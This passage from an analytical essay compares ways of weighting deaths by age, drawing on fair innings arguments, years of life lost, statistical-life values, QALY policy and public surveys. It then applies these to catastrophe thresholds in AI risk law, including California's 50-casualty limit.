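The table gives each death's weight relative to a death at 25. For Williams's rule, it shows two totals for the whole life lost. One uses the nearly flat weights for people with a normal future, estimated between his published ages and extended to 85. The other uses the logarithm formula for lives cut short. Harris and the designers of the complete lives system never gave numbers for their lower priorities, so the table shows only the order.

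| Age at death | One per death | Plain YLL | Harris, span of 70 | Williams, normal future | Williams, life cut short | Complete lives system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.27 | Below 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (highest) |
| 45 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | Below 1 |
| 65 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | Below a death at 45 |
| 85 | 1 | 0.16 | Below 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Lowest |

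Williams's weights barely change plain YLL if they are calculated from the lifespan a person could normally expect. If they are calculated from a life cut short, they make a child's death count for much more and an old person's for much less, so that a death at 5 counts for 26 times as much as a death at 85, compared with 8.4 times in plain YLL. Anyone who proposes "fair innings weights" for a disaster would have to say which calculation they mean.

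Harris's rule comes closest to a death count. It counts all deaths under 70 equally, and differs from a death count only when the choice is between saving someone 70 or older and someone under 70.

*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* describes another proposal, proportional shortfall, which ranks patients by the share of their remaining QALYs that an illness takes away. Death takes all of them at any age, so proportional shortfall gives every death equal weight, as the death count does.

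### Where to set the age

Critics say that any threshold age is arbitrary. Harris took his threshold of 70 from the Bible. The philosopher Daniel Callahan, who wanted medicine to stop trying to extend life after a person had lived a natural span, put that limit between the late seventies and early eighties. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, suggests that Harris's figure might now be 80.

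Tsuchiya thinks these ages follow local death rates, even when they are justified by ideas about complete lives or life plans. In a society where half of all people died before 50, the line would probably be around 50 or lower. This brings back the problem with national life tables. If each country sets its own fair innings, a person who dies at 55 has had a fair innings in a poor country but not in a rich one.

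A natural limit to human life would be a less arbitrary basis for the fair innings argument, but *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* argues that this basis may not last. If medicine can slow ageing by treating the diseases that come with it, lifespan has no fixed limit, and the argument can no longer justify refusing care to people who have passed the normal span.

Many useful legal lines, such as the voting age, are arbitrary in this sense, so this objection doesn't defeat the argument. It does count against a rule that treats people on either side of the line very differently. The objection is weaker against Williams's rule, because moving F doesn't change any ranking. But the choice of r is just as unsettled, and it does change how much priority the young get.

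### The old still want to live

A 75-year-old who wants to go on living may not feel that she has lived long enough. Harris answered that she and a younger patient both suffer an injustice if their lives end early, but only the younger one suffers the further injustice of losing a fair innings.

Rivlin (2000), in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, questions whether "injustice" is the right word for an early death. He separates what is unfair from what is merely unfortunate, and asks why fairness should concern only the length of a life. His doubt about the word is a good one in the case of disease. If a 30-year-old dies of a cancer that nobody could have prevented, it is hard to say who treated her unfairly. The doubt has less force when an attack or a negligent company causes the death, because then somebody did treat the victim unfairly.

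Williams accepted the consequences for himself. He wrote that his view "calls for self-restraint by us elderly" (quoted in *One and done?*). Mason and Towse (2008), in *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, say that he kept arguing this well into his retirement. His willingness to take low priority is admirable, but it doesn't show that a health service may impose it on people who haven't volunteered.

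### Groups with longer lives and people with harder ones

Williams's weights depend on how much lifetime health a person can expect, so members of long-lived groups get lower weights. Women generally live longer than men, so a healthy year would count for less for a woman than for a man of the same age, even if she was going to die young. Tsuchiya confirms that someone from an advantaged group gets a lower weight than someone of the same age from a disadvantaged one, and she and Williams later studied what this meant for gender and social class.

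Giving more weight to people who expect fewer lifetime QALYs also helps poorer people. Williams estimated that men in the lower social classes could expect about 57 QALYs at birth, compared with 65.8 for men in the higher ones, so the lower-class men's years would count for 15% more. Disabled people, whose lifetime totals are lower, would regain some of the priority that QALY maximisation takes from them. Anyone who welcomes these results but objects to women's years counting for less needs a reason for treating the groups differently. One possible reason is that injustice causes the gap between social classes, whereas the gap between women and men is at least partly biological.

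Most of this problem disappears when we count people who have been killed. If a man and a woman die in the same fire at 60, each has had 60 years of life, whatever the average lifespan for their sex. If the formula for lives cut short uses the same life table for both sexes, their deaths count equally unless one of them had been in worse health.

Age is also a poor guide to how good a life has been. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, compares a person near the end of youth who has had 350 units of resources with a person twice as old who has had only 200. A rule based on age saves the younger person, while a rule designed to equalise people's shares over their whole lives saves the older one. Philosophers often call the second rule the complete lives view, but it is different from the complete lives system of Persad and colleagues.

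Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, draws a similar conclusion about old people as a group. Their lifetimes vary widely, partly because of injustices of gender, race, class and disability, so giving low priority to everyone over some age would disadvantage some of the people who have had least. He thinks age might still matter a little for children, because people who die in childhood are always among the worst off. This distinction is worth keeping, because a rule can give extra weight to the deaths of children without giving less weight to the deaths of the old than to those of the middle-aged.

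### Daniels and the whole lifespan

Is it discrimination to give old people less? The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that it needn't be, because everyone passes through every age. A rule that favours white patients over black ones leaves the same people worse off all their lives. A rule that favours 50-year-olds over 70-year-olds treats each person well at 50 and badly at 70. His argument, as Tsuchiya describes it, goes like this:

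1. Each person has a fair share of health care for their whole life, and the question is how to spread it over the stages of that life.
2. A prudent person who knew all the facts would want the best chance of carrying out their life plans.
3. Most life plans need a normal lifespan, and few need twice that.
4. So, when resources are short, the prudent person would spend more on reaching a normal span and less on extending life beyond it.
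5. If the rule stays the same over people's lives, everyone gets the same deal, and nobody has a complaint of unequal treatment.

The final step does not hold for people who are already 80 when a country adopts the rule, because they are disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it earlier. *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* (Brauer 2008) explains that Daniels separates fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts, and argues that the two are more closely connected than he first thought.

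Other philosophers reject the appeal to whole lives, and Wagland reports two of their views. Geoffrey Cupit argues that people have the same moral status throughout life, so treating someone worse in old age wrongs them even if they were treated well before. Dennis McKerlie thinks people who are badly off now can have a claim to priority whatever they enjoyed in the past. Both have a point that Daniels's arithmetic leaves out, since a lonely and frightened person of 85 gets little comfort from having had good care at 40.

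### Triage in the pandemic

In 2020 officials and doctors' organisations had to write rules for intensive care units that might run out of beds. Only a few of them adopted the fair innings argument, according to *Systemising triage*, a comparison of national guidelines. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society used it to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, preferring younger patients "who have lived through fewer life stages". The Canadian Medical Association made a similar suggestion. Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee went further and listed five age ranges to compare.

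Belgium's Advisory Committee on Bioethics and Spain's Ministry of Health explicitly refused to use age as a criterion for priority. The Spanish ministry thought that doing so violated equal human dignity. Persad and colleagues had already given a reply in 2009, much like Daniels's, that every old person was once below the priority age.

Emanuel and others published a widely discussed framework in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, based on four values: maximising benefits, treating people equally, rewarding usefulness to others, and giving priority to the worst off. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that the framework leaves open whether to maximise lives saved or life-years saved.

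Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years may conflict less in practice than the philosophy suggests. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated several rules for allocating ventilators. When there was one bed for every two patients, a rule that took age into account saved about 29 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery. The rules that considered age saved the most lives and the most life-years, probably because younger patients are more likely to survive on a ventilator. The advantage was much smaller when beds were very scarce or nearly sufficient. The researchers warn that such rules may not be legal because they discriminate by age.

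Among the rules that ignored age, the best saved about 8 more lives and 410 more life-years per 1,000 patients than the worst. That is about 51 life-years per extra survivor, too many to come from the extra survivors alone, so the best rule probably also saved a younger mix of patients.

Philosophers still disagree. Savulescu proposes weighing Harris's two positions against utilitarian and contractualist ones and writing the result into an algorithm for allocating ventilators. Holm criticises the age-blind view Harris ended with because it gives health planners no way to compare saving lives with relieving pain or replacing hips.

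### From sharing care to counting victims

Much of the fair innings argument depends on patients competing for care, which the victims of an attack don't do. Harris allowed a hospital to withhold an old person's bonus years only when necessary to help somebody else reach 70. An attacker who kills a care home resident takes those years without helping anyone else reach 70. So Harris's argument gives no reason to leave people over 70 out of a death toll, or to count each of them as a fraction of a death.

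Part of the argument still applies to catastrophes. Harris also thought that dying young is a greater misfortune than dying old, which is a claim about the deaths themselves. Williams's version is about outcomes over a whole life, so it applies as easily to a disaster as to a hospital. It would widen the difference between the two attacks. If the pupils are 15 and the residents 85, the formula for lives cut short makes the school attack about 20 times as bad as the care home attack, compared with 9.3 times in plain YLL.

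People again compete to be saved when a government can stop only one of the two attacks. Harris's 1985 advice to give as many people as possible the chance of a fair innings then favours the school, where 40 people are under 70, over the care home, where everyone has reached that age. But he meant that advice for candidates who differ only in age, and here the numbers differ too. He never said how many residents would outweigh one pupil. His later view favours the 60 residents. Holm quotes him as writing that in unforeseen and massive disasters "our first duty is to try to save the maximum number of lives possible".

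Holm's puzzle about counting is also a reason to count deaths in this setting. He argues that "lives saved" is an unreliable number, because a patient on a ventilator has their life saved again every time a new carer takes over. A death toll doesn't have this problem, because a person can die only once.

Daniels's argument applies least well to AI catastrophe. It would require people to receive stronger protection from disasters when young in exchange for weaker protection when old. A single attack involves no such exchange. A permanent law might provide it for people who live under the law from birth to old age, but a resident who is 85 when the law takes effect would get the weaker protection without ever having had the stronger.

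## How governments price lives and what the public prefers

When governments decide whether a guard rail, a cleaner power station or a lockdown is worth its cost, many put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. They rarely ask explicitly whether a young person's death is worse than an old person's, but age can still affect the result. An agency can assign the value to each death prevented or to each year of life gained, and counting years generally gives more weight to saving younger people.

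### From a wage to a value per life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money value that governments put on preventing one expected death. Economists mostly derive it from wages, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones. Suppose two construction jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, one more of them will die each year on average, and together they earn an extra $10 million for running that risk. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives the same figure:

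VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = $10 million

Economists measure the $1,000 in the example, and The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) describes the $10 million as a mere convenience. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that sum. The US Coast Guard likewise tells its economists that a VSL of $13.2 million means people would pay about $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or would want $132 to face it.

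The value of a statistical life only works for small risks. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, point out that a typical person might pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, but that most people couldn't pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. Jones's model of extinction starts from a payment of $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk.

The wage studies also cover only people with jobs, so they include no children and hardly any retired people. VSL rises with income because richer people pay more for safety. Federal agencies ignore income differences within the United States, but analysts usually scale the value down for poorer countries. With that method, the United States had 25% of the world's COVID-19 deaths by early July 2020 but 41% of the world's mortality cost. A death count or a YLL total from a standard life table avoids this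 problem because it doesn't weight deaths by income.

### From a life to a year

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the money value of one expected year of life gained. A few studies measure it directly, but analysts usually just divide:

VSLY = VSL ÷ remaining life expectancy

To value a year of life, analysts normally divide the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the discounted years remaining. Robinson and colleagues used a VSL of $10.63 million, following US health department guidance, and a worker aged 40, the average age in the wage studies. At a 3% discount rate, that worker has about 23.3 discounted years left, so each one is worth $455,484.

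An analyst can't assign people of different ages both the same value per life and the same value per year of life. If every life is worth $10.63 million, each remaining year is worth far more for an 85-year-old than for a baby, because the same sum covers fewer years. If every year is worth $455,484, the baby's life is worth more than the 85-year-old's. The table uses figures from Robinson and colleagues, and its second column divides $10.63 million by the discounted years that their figures imply.

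| Age | Value per year, if every life is worth $10.63 million | Value per life, if every year is worth $455,484 | Value per life, following workers' own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | $349,000 | $13.88 million | $5.38 million |
| 15–24 | $383,000 | $12.64 million | $5.38 million |
| 35–44 | $455,000 | $10.63 million | $10.63 million |
| 55–64 | $642,000 | $7.54 million | $8.15 million |
| 75–84 | $1.30 million | $3.72 million | $8.15 million |
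| 85 and over | $2.39 million | $2.03 million | $8.15 million |

The last column comes from a wage study by the economists Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi, in which the value people put on their own safety rises through early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls. Economists call this an inverse U. One explanation is that this value follows how much people spend at each age.

Robinson and colleagues say that neither theory nor evidence supports a constant value per year. The evidence for a constant value per statistical life (VSL) isn't much better. Some studies of older workers find that VSL stays flat or rises with age, while other surveys find that it falls or find no clear relationship. Both constants are therefore conventions, and an agency that uses either one is making a judgment about age, whether or not it means to.

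The choice of unit determines which of the two attacks is worth more to prevent. At $10.63 million per life, preventing the care home attack is worth $638 million and preventing the school attack $425 million. At $455,484 per discounted year of life, preventing the care home attack is worth about $127 million and preventing the school attack about $533 million.

### One lockdown, priced two ways

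Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Thunström and colleagues compared social distancing in the United States with doing nothing, in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*. They estimated that distancing would cost $7.2 trillion in lost output and save about 1.24 million lives. Valuing each life at $10 million, they put the benefits at $12.4 trillion, $5.2 trillion more than the cost.

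Robinson and colleagues recalculated the value of those lives using the ages of the 88,243 Americans whose COVID-19 deaths the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded between February and May 2020. About 81% were 65 or older. The researchers weighted the value for each age group by its share of the deaths to get an average value per death, then multiplied that by the number of lives saved to get the benefit.

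| Method | Average value per death | Benefit of distancing | Benefit minus $7.2 trillion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every life | $10.63 million | $13.16 trillion | +$5.96 trillion |
| Inverse U | $8.31 million | $10.30 trillion | +$3.10 trillion |
| Same value for every year | $4.47 million | $5.54 trillion | −$1.66 trillion |

The policy was well worth its cost when its benefits were counted in lives saved, but not when they were counted in years of life saved. Thunström and colleagues had estimated that it would break even at $5.85 million per life, and valuing the average victim's life by the year gives less than that.

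The middle row is less reliable than it looks. The wage study stopped at age 62, so Robinson and colleagues assumed that the value stays level after that age, and most of the people who died were older. A second version of the same wage data, which doesn't adjust for the year people were born, gives an average of only $4.18 million, and with that figure distancing also fails the cost-benefit test. Robinson and colleagues prefer the adjusted version because people born in different years earn different amounts over their lives. That is a fair reason, but an adjustment for birth year is an odd basis for deciding on a national lockdown.

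They also assumed that the victims would otherwise have lived as long as anyone else their age. The Italian and Hungarian adjustments for illness suggest that this somewhat overstates how long they would have lived, and correcting it would lower the life-year figure further.

In another study they repriced, distancing was worthwhile whether they counted lives or years. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had modelled a uniform lockdown that saved 8.7 million lives at a cost of $2.15 trillion, and those lives are worth $38.9 trillion even when valued by the year. The two models' estimates of how many people distancing would save differ by a factor of seven, while the choice between lives and years changes the benefit by a factor of 2.4.

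### One value for every age

Most American agencies use a single value of a statistical life (VSL) for everybody. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) follows a method the department adopted in 2013. The department's current figure, effective from 20 March 2026, is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. The whole increase comes from rising prices and incomes.

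The best-known attempt to value lives differently by age ended badly. In the early 2000s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied a rule on snowmobile emissions and the Clear Skies initiative, a plan to cut pollution from power stations. Some of its calculations valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger person at $3.7 million, according to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, had pushed for the method.

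Older people noticed the discount, and protesters in Los Angeles wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off" (*Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, Los Angeles Times). On 7 May 2003 the EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, announced that the agency had dropped the discount, which she said it had never used to make policy (*Seniors Are 100% Citizens Again Under EPA*, Los Angeles Times, 2003). But John Graham, the OMB official who had championed the approach, insisted that it was valid and would still play a part in decisions (*Bush Policy Places Lesser Value on Lives of Elderly*, ElderLawAnswers).

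The 37% discount probably got too much blame for the gap between the EPA's two estimates of the benefits of Clear Skies. The main analysis put them at $93 billion, and the alternative analysis, which used the discount, put them at $11 billion. Applying the discount to every death would only reduce $93 billion to about $59 billion, so other, lower assumptions in the alternative analysis must account for the rest.

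OMB published Circular A-4, its general guidance on regulatory analysis, that September. The circular suggests that agencies consider presenting both VSL and VSLY estimates, and says those using VSLY should adopt a larger value per year for senior citizens. This is close to a compromise between a constant VSL and a constant VSLY, since a yearly value that rises with age brings the result closer to an equal value per life.

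The 2003 circular is in force again. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump directed OMB by executive order to reinstate it (the order is quoted in the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

A more recent attempt went in the other direction, giving more weight to the young. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18, to about $26 million, when testing how sensitive its results were. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives several reasons:

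- The evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and none about dangerous products.
- The value of a person's safety would have halved on their eighteenth birthday.
- Courts might strike down rules that relied on it.
- It could have led the commission to neglect older people, whose needs Congress had told it to consider.

The birthday objection is a good argument against that particular rule, but a weaker defence of the single value that replaced it, which implies that a year of life at 85 is worth nearly seven times as much as a year of a baby's life.

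The federal health department's guidance recommends adjusting for age as a secondary check when a policy mostly affects the very old or the very young. This check uses a constant value per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

Australia also has a standard VSL that is the same at every age, but discounting makes deaths prevented later count for less. In a worked example from the Office of Impact Analysis (2026), a policy prevents 24 deaths over nine years, each valued at A$5.87 million, and the benefits are discounted at 7% a year. A death prevented in 2033 therefore counts for about A$3.4 million, over 40% less than the undiscounted value.

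### Britain uses both

The UK Treasury's Green Book, the manual for judging public spending, has given officials three ways to value safety, according to a UK government overview. The first, the value of a prevented fatality, is the British name for VSL. The value of a statistical life-year covers changes in how long people live, and the QALY also covers their health. The UK government's *Annexe 5* (2020) explains that the usual method derives the value of a life-year from the value of a prevented fatality.

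Government departments use different measures. The Department for Transport applies the value of a prevented fatality to road schemes, while the environment department's update of its air pollution costs uses the Green Book's value for a QALY (Defra, 2025). An 85-year-old killed by a lorry therefore counts as one full fatality, the same as a 25-year-old, but if the lorry's exhaust kills the same person, the loss is the number of healthy years it took. There is a practical case for this, because road deaths have identifiable victims, whereas pollution shortens many lives by uncertain amounts and nobody can say exactly who died of it. But it also means that road schemes and clean air schemes are judged by different measures when they compete for money.

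Even the price of a QALY varied. In May 2025 the Green Book's value was £70,000, while NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000, with a higher value for very rare diseases (Regulatory Policy Committee, *How should government choose between different life saving policy options?*, 2025).

HM Treasury published a much shorter edition of *The Green Book* on 5 February 2026 and withdrew the earlier editions. *The Green Book* (2026) still tells officials to value social benefits in money where they can, and counts longer life expectancy among those benefits.

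Some economists would like to replace the current patchwork with values of a life, a year and a QALY that all come from the same source. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes starting from gains in life expectancy and people's own preferences about health and long life. This would make the three values consistent for each person, but it wouldn't settle whether a government should treat people of different ages alike.

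### The American quarrel with QALYs

The United States government has resisted using the QALY in public insurance for decades. In the early 1990s Oregon tried to rank treatments for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly by the quality of life they produced. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 because it thought it discriminated against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but forbids it to use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending somebody else's.

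That last rule protects people by age as well as disability. It clearly forbids valuing a year of life at 80 less than a year at 30, but it's less clear whether giving someone five more years has to count as much as giving someone else fifty.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a Boston non-profit that assesses whether drug prices are fair, developed a measure called equal value of life years gained to answer the disability objection. For the years a patient would have lived anyway, it counts improvements in health just as a QALY does. It gives every year the treatment adds the same weight, whatever the patient's health. That weight is 0.851, roughly the average quality of life among Americans.

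A drug that gives ten more years to a disabled patient whose quality of life is rated 0.5 gains 5 QALYs. A drug that gives ten more years to a patient of average health gains about 8.5, so the disabled patient's drug looks like much worse value. Under the new measure, both drugs gain about 8.5.

The drawback of equal value of life years gained is that it counts good and bad extra years the same. In Beckstead and Ord's clinic, Beth preferred 35 years with her sight to 60 years without it. The measure scores these options at about 30 and 51, which favors the treatment she doesn't want. It also doesn't adjust for age, since a treatment that adds more years still scores higher. For counting people killed in an attack, the measure hardly differs from standard YLL, because both give a disabled victim's lost years the same weight as anyone else's.

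### Asking people directly

Wages show what people will pay for their own safety, but not whom they think a government should save. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people by telephone which lives a government should save. Most of the answers about age came from a national sample of 1,000 American households in 1991, and the rest from a poll in the Washington area.

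The interviewers described two equally expensive medical programmes to find cures for diseases and said there was only enough money for one. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds (or, for some respondents, 40-year-olds). The other would save people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds, in numbers that varied between respondents. In a follow-up question, the interviewers changed the number of people the second programme would save, to make whichever programme the respondent had rejected more attractive.

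| 60-year-olds saved by the other programme | For each younger person saved | Chose to save 200 aged 20 | Chose to save 200 aged 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 95% | 92% |
| 250 | 1.25 | 84% | 89% |
| 400 | 2 | 85% | 86% |
| 600 | 3 | 86% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 56% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 3,500 | 17.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 6,000 | 30 | 40% | 40% |

After smoothing these results, Cropper and colleagues concluded that the median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. (Their introduction says eight, and their abstract seven.)

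Valuing one 20-year-old's life as much as seven 60-year-olds' is a very steep ratio. On the GBD life table, a 20-year-old has about 2.3 times as many years left as a 60-year-old, and Williams's fair innings formula, which gives extra weight to lives cut short, yields a ratio of only about 3.7. The survey didn't give respondents life expectancies, but they are unlikely to have thought a 20-year-old had seven times as long to live. Respondents of all ages gave similar answers, so the result wasn't just young people favoring their own age group.

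Respondents were split in a way the median doesn't show. About 85% chose the 20-year-olds when the older group was two or three times as large, but only 56% did when it was five times as large. The share then fell more slowly, and 40% still chose the younger people at thirty to one. Many respondents seem to have followed something closer to a rule of saving young people first than an exchange rate between young and old lives. A threshold that counts one young life as equal to seven old ones would match almost nobody's view.

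Respondents treated 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds almost alike, and the best-fitting statistical model put the most valued age at 28. These preferences are closer to the age weights in the first GBD study, which peaked at 25, than to plain YLL, which gives the most weight to the youngest.

The answers also conflict with the wage evidence. In the inverse-U column of the earlier table, the value of a life is $5.38 million at ages 15 to 24 and $8.15 million at ages 55 to 64. Both results can be right. Young workers have little money and accept risks for modest pay, but that doesn't mean they or anyone else think their deaths matter less. An agency that used age-specific wage data to decide whom to protect would be acting on what young workers accept for risk and ignoring what people think about whose deaths matter.

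The same surveys asked about deaths at different dates. The median respondent valued saving 2.3 lives in five years' time the same as saving one today, whereas Australia's 7% discount rate implies a figure of only 1.4. Some respondents explained that technology would probably save the later victims anyway. That is a forecast rather than a preference, so the public's preference for saving people now may be weaker than 2.3 suggests. Cropper and colleagues admit that a telephone call of 12 to 15 minutes is an imperfect way to ask these questions.

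In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Young characters were about 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China.

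The number of answers is huge, but the people who gave them chose to visit the site and were disproportionately young men. The game also showed cartoon figures of a child or an elderly person with no other information about their lives, which made age hard to ignore. The results are good evidence that the preference exists in many places, but they are a poor guide to how strong it is in any one of them.

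During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to an older patient who had arrived first or to a younger one. They ran the study online, first with 414 people and then with 1,276. Some participants first had to imagine that they were equally likely to be either patient, which is the veil of ignorance test that Singer and colleagues had relied on. Those participants were more willing to save the younger patient, and the shift was largest among older participants, who otherwise tended to favour treating whoever came first. On this evidence, many people behind the veil do prefer the patient with more years to gain, although Harris had argued that they would have no reason to.

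## Which unit an AI threshold should use

Wage studies, regulations and opinion surveys differ on how much more a young person's death should count than an old person's, but a threshold needs a single number. AI risk researchers have mostly chosen their units for practical reasons.

### Units in AI risk research

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that AI companies and regulators define such limits, which are common in other dangerous industries. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

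By this definition, California's law sets only part of a risk threshold, because it gives a severity, more than 50 casualties, but no probability, only the words "foreseeable and material". The choice of probability may matter more than the choice of unit. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

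They see an advantage in using the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, for different kinds of risk. A company that limits cyber risk and biological risk to the same expected number of deaths will spread its safety effort more consistently than one that sets each limit separately. They suggest starting with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as fatalities. They also list the value of a human life among the judgments that make any limit hard to agree on.

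Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that "our appetites for risk may differ significantly" if we judge AI risks by their effect on "quality of life" instead of the number of lives lost. A virus that killed 100 people and left a million ill for a year would look far worse by quality of life, while a heatwave that killed 100 people who had only weeks to live would look less bad.

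Anterola and colleagues use two units. They estimate cyber harm in dollars a year because most of the evidence on cybercrime consists of damage estimates. For biological attacks they call casualties "the natural unit", partly because they can compare a casualty figure with California's threshold without a disputed conversion. They describe that threshold as more than 50 deaths, leaving out serious injuries, as the committee summaries did. They keep the value of a statistical life (VSL) for converting between the two units, citing the US Department of Transportation but giving no figure.

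Converting dollar losses to deaths at the department's current VSL of $14.2 million gives some odd results. Anterola and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, which converts to about 4,800 deaths. Nearly three quarters of the sum comes from phishing, email scams, common malware and ransomware against small firms, so the conversion treats a year of extra low-level cybercrime as equal to about 3,500 deaths.

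If each year of life has the same value, the number of deaths equal to the $67.9 billion depends on the victims' ages. At Robinson and colleagues' $455,484 per discounted year, it is about 4,900 if the victims are babies or 33,000 if they are aged 85 and over.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measure all harm in dollars. They study loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Of the scenarios they found in 130 publications, 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on, and those figures range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, which is at the top of that range.

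Dividing $550 trillion by about 8 billion people gives a little under $70,000 each. At the American value of $14.2 million each, the total would be about $114,000 trillion, roughly 200 times as much. World income per person is roughly a sixth of American income per person, and reducing the value to a sixth would still give a total more than 30 times the $550 trillion.

The choice matters more for smaller events, because extinction ranks worst whatever dollar value is placed on a death. Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary of a serious loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of threats to the nation. An event whose only harm was deaths would have to kill about 20,000 people to reach that threshold if each death were valued at $70,000, but only 99 at $14.2 million. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the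 perfect proxy for severity and suggest health or wellbeing scales as alternatives.

### What the legal numbers imply

California's two limits, 50 casualties and $1 billion, imply $20 million per casualty, which is 1.4 times the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. At the department's value, $1 billion matches about 70 deaths, and a limit matching 50 deaths would be $710 million.

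Valuing years instead of lives widens the gap. At Robinson and colleagues' value per year, $1 billion equals 72 deaths of babies, 94 deaths of people aged 35 to 44, or 493 deaths of people aged 85 and over. By any of these measures, the law sets a lower threshold for deaths than for financial loss. The difference is even larger for serious injuries, which are valued below deaths on any standard scale.

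Inflation will narrow the gap between California's $20 million per casualty and the VSL, because the dollar figure needs adjusting as prices rise and the casualty figure doesn't. Stix and colleagues raised the $1 billion limit in a 2011 government assessment to $1.4 billion to account for inflation. If prices rise as much over the next 14 years and California's figures stay the same, $20 million per casualty will be worth about $14 million in today's money, almost exactly the current VSL.

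Suppose lawmakers replaced a threshold of 50 casualties with one of 1,000 years of life lost (YLL). The table shows how many deaths would reach the new threshold and how many YLL 50 deaths would amount to.

| Who dies | Years per death | Deaths needed for 1,000 years | Years lost in 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail care home residents (illustration) | 5 | 200 | 250 |
| Dutch seasonal influenza victims | 9 | 112 | 450 |
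| People aged 85, GBD life table | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| COVID-19 victims in 81 countries | 16 | 63 | 800 |
| 2009 influenza victims, United States | 45 | 23 | 2,250 |
| People in their late twenties, GBD life table | 60 | 17 | 3,000 |

A threshold of 1,000 years of life lost would be about as strict as the present threshold of 50 deaths for an attack whose victims were like those of COVID-19. It would be three times as strict for an attack on young adults, and up to four times as lax for an attack on care homes. No threshold in years is equivalent to 50 deaths for every group of victims, so lawmakers who switched units would also be deciding which groups to protect less.

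### Four designs and five cases

A law could define catastrophe in at least four ways:

- a casualty count with a threshold of more than 50, as now;
- years of life lost, with a threshold of 1,000;
- disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), also with a threshold of 1,000;
- the present casualty count as the trigger, with the victims' ages and YLL reported beside it.

The table applies the designs to five cases. The injuries in the third and fourth cases have a disability weight of 0.2 and last 40 years. These are the invented figures used earlier to explain DALYs. The fourth design gives the same answer as the first because the years it reports don't affect the trigger.

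| Case | More than 50 casualties | 1,000 YLL | 1,000 DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack kills 60 care home residents aged 85 | Yes (60) | No (600) | No (600) |
| Attack kills 40 pupils aged 15 | No (40) | Yes (2,960) | Yes (2,960) |
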